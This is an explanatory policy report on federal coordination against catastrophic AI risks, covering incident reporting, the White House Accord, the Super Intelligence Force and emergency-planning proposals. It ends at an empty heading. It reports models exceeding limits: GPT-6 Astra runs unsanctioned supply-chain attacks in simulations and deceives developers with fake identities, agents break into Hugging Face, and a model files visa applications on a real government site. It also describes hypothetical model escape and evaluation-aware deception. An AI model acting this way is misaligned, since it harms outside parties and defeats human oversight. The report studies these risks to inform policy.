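# How a Federal Government Could Coordinate Urgent Action on Catastrophic AI Risks

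## What the risks are and what a federal government can do about them

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or enables mass deaths, nationwide infrastructure failure or a lasting loss of human control. The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a small number of companies build. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The paper defines an AI catastrophe as one on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. A California law of 2025 uses a similar threshold.

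No country has yet tested a national programme for an AI catastrophe. Supporters of such a programme disagree about who should run it and what it should have the power to forbid.

### Three cases

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, users bypass a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and let whoever holds them run it. In the third, a company hands most of its AI research to a model and ends up with a system it cannot control. Evidence about these risks has emerged since then, though unevenly.

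Biological and chemical weapons are a concern because a model could supply the know-how that most would-be attackers lack. Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026, as Wasil and colleagues recount. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold. The protections guard against theft of the model's weights and against users who try to trick it into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. The US government's testing centre now lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" it will focus on, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

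Still, "could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "found", and a list of priorities does not report test results. The main doubt is how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. A model may answer exam questions about pathogens correctly but be of little use to someone who could have looked up the answers and has never worked in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend human uplift studies, experiments that measure how much further people get with the model than with other tools alone.

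The evidence on cyberattacks is newer and more direct. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no planted weakness for the model to find, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

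AISI itself gave reasons for caution. Because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without login details, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards in the public versions. A real attacker would first have to break into the network, and then avoid or outpace any security staff monitoring it. Cutting off a country's power or water would also be much harder than attacking one simulated company, and Zero Energy does not measure how much harder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless called the result "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

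Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In September 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It frequently asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

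None of this touched a real system, because other language models simulated the outside world. The main doubt about the result is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed the setting was fake and behaved differently because of it. The result is harder to dismiss on those grounds since the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the real systems of outside organisations. But disregarding limits is only half of the definition. AISI's researchers could end a run at any time, so the test does not measure whether people could stop such a system once it had escaped.

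### The four phases of emergency management

Emergency managers sort their work by when it happens. China's Emergency Response Law, which Zhang and colleagues apply to AI, has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. American emergency managers more often speak of mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, which cover preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These lists divide much the same work differently. The important distinction in each is between mitigation, which comes before an event and makes it less likely or less harmful, and response, which begins once the event has started. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the difference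 between fire-resistant building codes and fire escapes.

In the United States, almost any plan of this kind would involve four federal offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. In December 2026 it issued guidance on attacks by AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal disaster aid to the states. The Director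 of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

A hypothetical case shows what they would have to do in each phase. Suppose a frontier model escapes from an overnight test at an American company. It copies itself onto rented servers at two cloud providers, one abroad, and starts breaking into the control networks of electric utilities. By morning, parts of four states have no power, and nobody outside the company knows that the outages have a common cause.

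**Prevention and preparedness** would have begun long before that night. The company would have tested whether the model could escape a closed environment and written down in advance which result would make it isolate the model. The government would have decided which official takes the company's call, who then warns the utilities, and what each agency does next. It would also have rehearsed these steps with company staff. Even small omissions matter. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some employees see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to contact.

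**Monitoring and warning** depends on the company's engineers, who can see signs of trouble in the test logs, and on the cloud providers, who can watch their machines for a model that is copying itself. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, through which the utilities could have learned months earlier what such models can do. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that something has gone wrong. California already requires large developers to file one within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that report goes to the state government, and in this case the blackout may be outside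 California.

**Response** starts with the company shutting down every copy it controls. Cloud providers have to cut off the copies on rented servers, which the company does not control, and the foreign provider may want to hear from a government before it acts. CISA tells utilities what the intrusion looks like and how to isolate their equipment. State and local services get generators to hospitals, and FEMA sends federal supplies where the states run short. The October practices also include confirming that containment has worked before any agents go back to work, a step that tired people might skip.

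**Recovery** means restoring power and cleaning the affected networks, then finding out what happened. Zhang and colleagues favour a "blameless" investigation, which looks for failures without punishing anyone, because otherwise the engineers closest to the event will keep quiet. The company and the agencies would then rewrite their plans and practise them again in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated emergency.

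The federal government accepts at least part of this in principle. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "prudent planning is required" to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. *AI Incident Management* (2026), Raunak and Cihon's slides for the same workshop, opens with that passage.

### What a national government has and what it lacks

A company could carry out some of the steps in that story alone. Others need a national government, for four reasons.

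Intelligence agencies may hold secret evidence, which no company can see, about whether a foreign state stole a model's weights or is steering an attack. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the intelligence agencies and the defence, energy and homeland security departments.

A government can also compel companies to act. For example, an official with the right legal power can order a cloud provider to switch off a customer's servers, which a developer can only request. Some of these powers, including emergency powers, may already exist in law. States can compel companies too, as California does with its reporting rule, but a federal law can bind developers in all fifty states.

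Funding is another problem, because standing teams, exercises and spare equipment protect everyone and no single firm has much reason to pay for them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that the private sector lacks the commercial incentives to manage risks to the national interest. The federal government has spent little on testing so far. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

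The last reason is that some incidents require contact with other governments. When copies of a model are running on a server abroad, or another country might mistake the attack for an act of war, federal officials have to speak to their counterparts there. CNAS recommends working out how to do this beforehand, with adversaries as well as allies.

The government lacks most of the technical knowledge. The engineers who understand a frontier model work for its developer, which also holds the weights, the logs and the computers. CNAS describes expertise in advanced AI as "concentrated in a handful of companies", with the government "playing catch-up". CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so its access depends on their consent. ABC News reported that by November 2026 CAISI had also lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The companies also depend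 on the government, because they have little national security expertise of their own.

### Why states and provinces are involved

In a federal system such as the United States, Canada or Australia, a constitution divides power between a national government and states or provinces. In all three countries, states or provinces and their local governments run most emergency services, because public safety is largely their legal responsibility and because police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews have to be close to the people they serve. The national government usually steps in when a disaster is more than a state or province can manage.

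This arrangement suits disasters that happen in one place, but an AI incident may span several states. A company in California could build a model that runs on servers in Virginia and blacks out a city in Ohio. Ohio could send ambulances, but it could not readily inspect the developer or shut down the servers.

Meanwhile, states have begun to regulate developers. California has its 24-hour rule, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Congress could preempt both laws, which means overriding them with a national law, or it could set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. California could keep its 24-hour rule under a 72-hour floor, but not under full preemption. Zhang and colleagues say that preempting these state laws would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive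 order.

### Four positions

People who want the federal government to act on these risks fall roughly into four camps.

- **Voluntary coordination led by the White House.** The president's staff would bring agencies and companies together, and companies would police themselves under agreements such as the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, in line with the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them that Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).
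- **Emergency planning within existing agencies.** CISA, FEMA, CAISI and others would add AI to the plans and exercises they already run, using existing authorities, the legal powers that the government can use without new legislation.
- **A permanent federal regulator.** Congress would create a lasting body with the power to inspect developers, set binding rules and penalise those who break them.
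- **A halt to development.** The government would stop companies from building more capable frontier models until adequate safeguards exist.

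## Voluntary coordination led by the White House

The US government has adopted the first of these positions. Between July 2025 and December 2026, President Donald Trump's administration built its system of voluntary coordination from a policy plan, executive orders, two task forces and an agreement with six companies. None of these needed a vote in Congress.

### The case for it

The administration's main argument is that falling behind China is dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," Jay Clayton told the Wall Street Journal when he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that coming second would increase the threats from America's adversaries, including some that nobody has identified yet, and that being first would make them easier to deal with. For example, a country with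 the best models can look for flaws in its own power grid before an enemy finds them. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Clayton had already rejected a pause in development in a CNBC interview on 30 September 2026.

This is a serious argument against slowing American companies while Chinese companies carry on. It has less force against rules that take developers little time, such as a duty to tell the government about a serious incident. It also depends on China not restraining its own developers. Chinese officials have visited the country's AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. A lead over China also does not protect against an American model that escapes. OpenAI, an American company,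 built the agents that broke into the AI firm Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

The administration also worries that early rules would protect established companies. A large developer can pay for a compliance department, while a small start-up may not be able to. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum that set up a team to challenge state AI laws, repeats the complaint that a patchwork of state rules is hardest on start-ups. Lawmakers can partly avoid this by exempting small firms, as California and New York do by applying their reporting laws only to large developers. Voluntary coordination can also favour established companies, because the companies that the White House invites to take part help shape the standards.

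Finally, the White House can move faster than Congress. Trump gave agencies between 30 and 60 days to carry out most of his June 2026 order on AI. Within nine weeks of signing the White House Accord, six companies had agreed on dates for carrying it out. Over a similar period, Delo reports, federal bills on AI incident reporting and on the oversight of advanced models were stuck in Congress. White House staff can also settle disputes between departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security, because the president can give orders to both secretaries, who cannot give orders to each other.

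### The Action Plan and the June 2026 order

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about growth. In it, the administration wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and told agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back and to revise or repeal them (reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The plan contains some safety measures. The administration acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on understanding and controlling these systems. It also wanted CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare ways of testing models, and intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects.

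These were recommendations, and the White House later gave other parts of the plan more attention. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that in January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized the plan for the House Science Committee as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He did not include preparing for an AI disaster.

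Trump went further on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Part of it concerns defence against cyberattacks. According to the full text in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding instructions to federal agencies on protecting civilian federal networks. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse would find software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the fixes.

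The order also created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, which works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and codebreaking agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold.
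3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order also does not create any power to stop a release if the tests go badly, and Trump included a clause that rules out using the order to require licences for new models.

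Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but criticised the administration for rebuilding what it had dismantled.

A separate presidential memorandum on AI in national security could complicate an emergency response. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that urgently needed to shut down every copy of a dangerous model might therefore have to get approval first if the military was using one.

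### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out much of the world's computing power, did not sign. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes these commitments from the text the White House posted on social media.

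Members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters report on the White House's statement about the meeting.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Milestone set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
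| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before. If engineers overlook a model's attempts to break out of a test, the internal team should notice. If the team stays quiet to protect a product launch, the auditor should find out and tell the board.

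The timetable improves on the September text because outsiders can now check whether a company has met a date. But the companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. This order may be harmless if the auditors help improve the standards, but it could also leave them checking each company against rules it wrote for itself. Deciding who is qualified to be an auditor is a separate problem.

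The larger gap is in reporting to the government. Delo points out that the signatories agreed to find and fix safety problems but not to notify regulators or report by any deadline. A company could discover that its model had broken into a utility, fix the fault, inform its board and still comply with the Accord without telling CISA. The planned reporting system is supposed to close that gap.

### The Super Intelligence Force

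Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. He said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Clayton is the chair. He is a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. His three vice-chairs are:

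- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The outside participants include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Its membership gives the group easy access to the president and several departments. None of the four leaders runs an agency that handles disasters, such as FEMA, or one that tests frontier models.

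The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Much of what is public about the charter comes from the press. According to Hindustan Times, it instructs the Force to review AI risks and the current ways of reporting hacks and breaches, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Industry would remain mainly responsible for managing risk. The review will cover energy, water, transport, agriculture, finance and emergency services, according to a second Hindustan Times article. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

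The group has 120 days to report to Trump. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts this period from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, which makes the report due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would make it due on 1 February.

At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". These areas closely match the three main kinds of catastrophic AI risk, so the report could give the government a common account of the dangers. However, Sacks co-chairs the council and participates in the Force, which makes the report less independent than an outside review.

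Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders have divided some of the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is designing the system companies will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The need for such a system had become obvious a few days earlier, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, then found and used the real one on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The Force's leaders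 then told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

In this case Anthropic found the problem and reported it without any federal law requiring it to, which is how voluntary coordination should work. But the applications had begun in May, and the public did not hear about them until October. A model that was attacking hospitals could do a lot of damage in five months. A useful reporting system would need a deadline, a definition of what counts as an incident, and someone on duty to receive reports. The administration had not announced any of these when it gave Michael the job.

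### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October and the department announced it on 5 November. National Law Review sets out its six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI;
- stop different offices from getting in each other's way;
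- recommend which offences to pursue first;
- act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
- take over the work of the January team on state AI laws and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance, and advise on legislation.

The Justice Department's task force on AI misuse includes representatives from the FBI and the department's criminal, civil, antitrust and national security divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. National Law Review warns that this could slow investigations. Blanche's memorandum lets prosecutors skip the notification when public safety is under imminent threat, so the delay should matter less in an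 emergency.

Unlike the Accord, this task force has prosecutors who can punish people who break the law. Its main targets, however, are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The federal computer-crime law that Trump told prosecutors to prioritise in June mostly punishes people who break into systems knowingly or intentionally. It suits cases where a criminal uses a model to attack a water company, but is a poor fit when a model breaks into a system during a test and nobody at the developer meant it to.

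### Objections and the administration's replies

Critics mainly object that companies can ignore the system without penalty. No federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, as Delo notes. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether the Force would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise.

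Clayton replied on 17 October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected and to prevent a repeat. He added that companies are responsible for what their products do and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. However, according to Stan, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

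Clayton has also argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could take a developer to court for advertising an audit it never carried out. The fear of lawsuits may also make companies more careful. But liability law mostly applies after the damage is done, and no company could pay full compensation for mass deaths or a nationwide blackout. Clayton likes to compare AI to aviation and financial markets, saying that America promoted aviation together with safety, and financial markets together with investor protection. In both cases, Congress went beyond liability law and created a regulator with binding powers.

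Mandatory rules can fail too. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A badly drafted law might therefore catch less than a voluntary system that companies take seriously. GovAI nonetheless concludes that current regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent investigators examine them.

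Funding is another weakness. The administration has disclosed no budget for the Force, and Trump made the June order subject to whatever funds Congress had already provided. CAISI, the office best placed to check companies' claims, has little to spend, even by Delo's higher figure of $15 million a year. The administration can answer that companies pay for their own controls and auditors. That saves taxpayers money, but it also makes auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and a government without its own testers cannot easily judge the quality of those audits.

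The White House has also drawn CAISI closer. CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding, and both groups could be right.

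The remaining objection is that the system may not last. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. A president can also undo this kind of work quickly. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, then brought back pre-release review in a voluntary form about 17 months later, according to PPC Land.

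Company pledges can also weaken when a new administration takes office. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 companies, including five of the Accord's six signatories, whether they would keep the voluntary safety commitments they had made under Biden. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The earlier pledges had some value. MIT Technology Review found that companies had made progress on security and on testing models by attacking them, but had more to do on public reporting. FedScoop cautions that the companies might have done some of this work anyway.

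The charter allows the administration to extend the Force beyond 120 days or hand its work to an agency. The Accord's signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Moving the work to an agency could keep the staff and the reporting system in place after the Force closes, but it would not give the staff any new power over companies. Unless Congress acted, the next president could still shut the programme down.

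## Emergency planning within existing agencies

The Super Intelligence Force has until February 2027 to recommend how the government could respond better to AI risks under existing authorities. People who favour emergency planning think the government should prepare first, whatever Congress later decides about regulation. They want existing agencies to write plans for an AI emergency, agree on who leads and who helps, and rehearse with AI companies.

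### The case for planning first

Most of this is inexpensive. The president can name a lead agency with a memo, and a tabletop exercise mostly takes staff time. To use invented figures, suppose a planning programme cost $50 million a year and would reduce the damage from a $100 billion AI disaster by 5%, or $5 billion. The programme would be worth its cost if the chance of such a disaster were above 1% a year. People who estimate that chance at 2% or at 20% should therefore both support funding it, though they may disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. The real threshold is probably lower, because much of the plan would also help in an ordinary cyberattack or epidemic.

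Emergency planning is also useful under very different forecasts of AI risk. When a blackout begins, officials may not know whether a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI model caused it, but hospitals need generators in all three cases.

Governments usually start by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts' estimates of when advanced systems will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The paper argues that it is easier to say what a government would have to do in a given crisis than how likely the crisis is.

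Incident-reporting laws also depend on this work. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting rules in the European Union, California and New York assume that somebody in government can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. Otherwise, a company could file a complete and accurate report within 24 hours to an office where nobody knows how to respond.

Expertise is the expensive part. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that independent proposals for CAISI's budget range from $59 million to $100 million a year, compared with about $10 million now. The increase would be large for a small office but tiny compared with the $700 billion or more that leading US companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure this year.

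### Hotlines, inspectors and drills

Wasil and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2024. They borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or what form they will take. They chose plausible scenarios and did not try to show that these were likely.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company has a model that speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Tests suggest the model can tell when it is being evaluated and will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The scientists see no clear sign that it is planning anything, but they do not believe they could tell if it were. The company uses the model for its own research anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will do the same. Outsiders would have little reason for alarm at this point, so a government that waited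 for visible damage would act too late.

Several of the paper's ten recommendations would help officials hear about such a problem sooner or act on it faster:

- regular government interviews with employees at frontier developers;
- at least one hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency;
- auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants;
- a unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities, coordinates departments and alerts national security advisers;
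- written plans with agreed triggers for activating them, and regular drills to find their flaws.

The paper also called for the government to clarify which agency was responsible for what. When the paper was written, the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's review of how ready the country is for disasters, did not cover AI risks.

Some of these measures go beyond existing powers. The government can set up a hotline immediately, but a company can refuse to let an auditor in unless a law or contract requires it to.

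### Awareness, agility and response

CNAS took up the idea in November 2025 and tried to make it acceptable to an administration that dislikes regulation. CNAS divided preparedness into three capacities: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

**Situational awareness** means knowing what frontier models can do and what dangers they pose. CNAS recommended that the government make CAISI its lead office for AI risks and that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It also recommended preparing a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

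The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 showed how much officials can miss. According to CNAS, OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had escaped until Hugging Face publicly described the attack about a week later. One of the models was for internal use only, and the government had no established way to assess such models. CNAS researchers responded by calling for mandatory incident reports. Eight months earlier, CNAS had wanted the government to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and hold it in reserve, so even people who start with planning may come to want new laws.

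**Policy agility** is the ability to change rules quickly. A federal regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to implementation. Agencies can shorten or skip public comment when they have "good cause", though critics say they overuse this exception. CNAS recommended writing policy playbooks in advance. Each would list the powers available against a particular risk and explain how to get a decision to the right official. A standing group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would keep the playbooks current and report to Congress, quarterly at first.

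Those reports would matter because Congress can move fast when its members already understand a problem. In March 2020 it took just over a week to negotiate and pass the CARES Act, its main economic relief law for COVID-19. The Super Intelligence Force now does some of the coordination CNAS had in mind, but CNAS wanted a group that met even when there was no crisis.

**Incident response** begins with agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. CNAS suggested three categories: attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security. It also wanted CISA to run regular exercises with companies and non-profits. CISA had held two in 2024, the first with the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to sharing information about AI cyber incidents that drew on lessons from both exercises.

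After an incident, someone has to find out what went wrong. The closest precedent for such investigations is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that began work in 2022. The board investigated a Chinese hack of US government email accounts hosted by Microsoft and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". But its members were part-time, it could not compel companies to hand over information, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CNAS proposed an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and subpoena power. This proposal would also need an act of Congress.

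### From scenarios to a list of functions

Planners who work from only a few scenarios can prepare for the wrong disaster. In the 2000s, the Department of Homeland Security built a list of national capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list also focused disproportionately on terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues, who worked in a programme at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, developed a five-step method to reduce this kind of bias.

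1. **Choose the classes of crisis.** The team used loss of control, AI-assisted biological threats, AI-assisted cyber threats, and power concentration, in which a few people use AI to gain or keep extreme power.
2. **Vary the scenarios within each class.** The team asked three either-or questions. For cyber threats, the questions were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the capability, and whether the AI acted alone or needed human approval. Three questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. Where several fitted, it took the more severe.
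3. **List what a government might need to do.** Each item pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that people are already using. The full list has 65 of these pairs, which the paper calls capabilities.
4. **Rate each capability in each scenario.**
5. **Choose a rule for setting priorities**, and rank the capabilities by how often they satisfy it.

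Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for the capability (A, applicable)? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation (D, deployable)? Would the response fail without it because nothing else could do the same job (N, necessary)? Raters then score the capability's effectiveness (E) and the harm the government's own action would cause (X, externalities), each from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score (S), from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's survival.

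If a model copied itself onto rented servers, the government would need a way to cut it off. It probably wouldn't have one unless someone had already made arrangements with the cloud providers. The developer cannot switch off servers it does not control, so government action would likely be necessary. A shutdown might be more effective in the first hour than after the model has spread to a dozen countries. The harm it caused would depend on how many hospitals and businesses lost their own services when the servers went down.

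Because timing can change a score this much, raters pick a moment for the government to act. They choose the earliest point at which the need exists, a good-faith government would know about the need and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

The team compared five rules. For each one, it counted the share of scenarios in which a capability met the rule's conditions.

| Rule | What it looks for | Conditions |
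|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps without severe side effects | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects | E = 3, X ≤ 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Helps, and costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2, X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | Helps, and has no substitute | N = yes, E ≥ 2 |
| Worst-case | Helps and has no substitute in the most severe scenarios | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 |

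None of the rules uses a probability. A scenario that most experts consider remote counts as much as one they expect next year.

### What the pilot found

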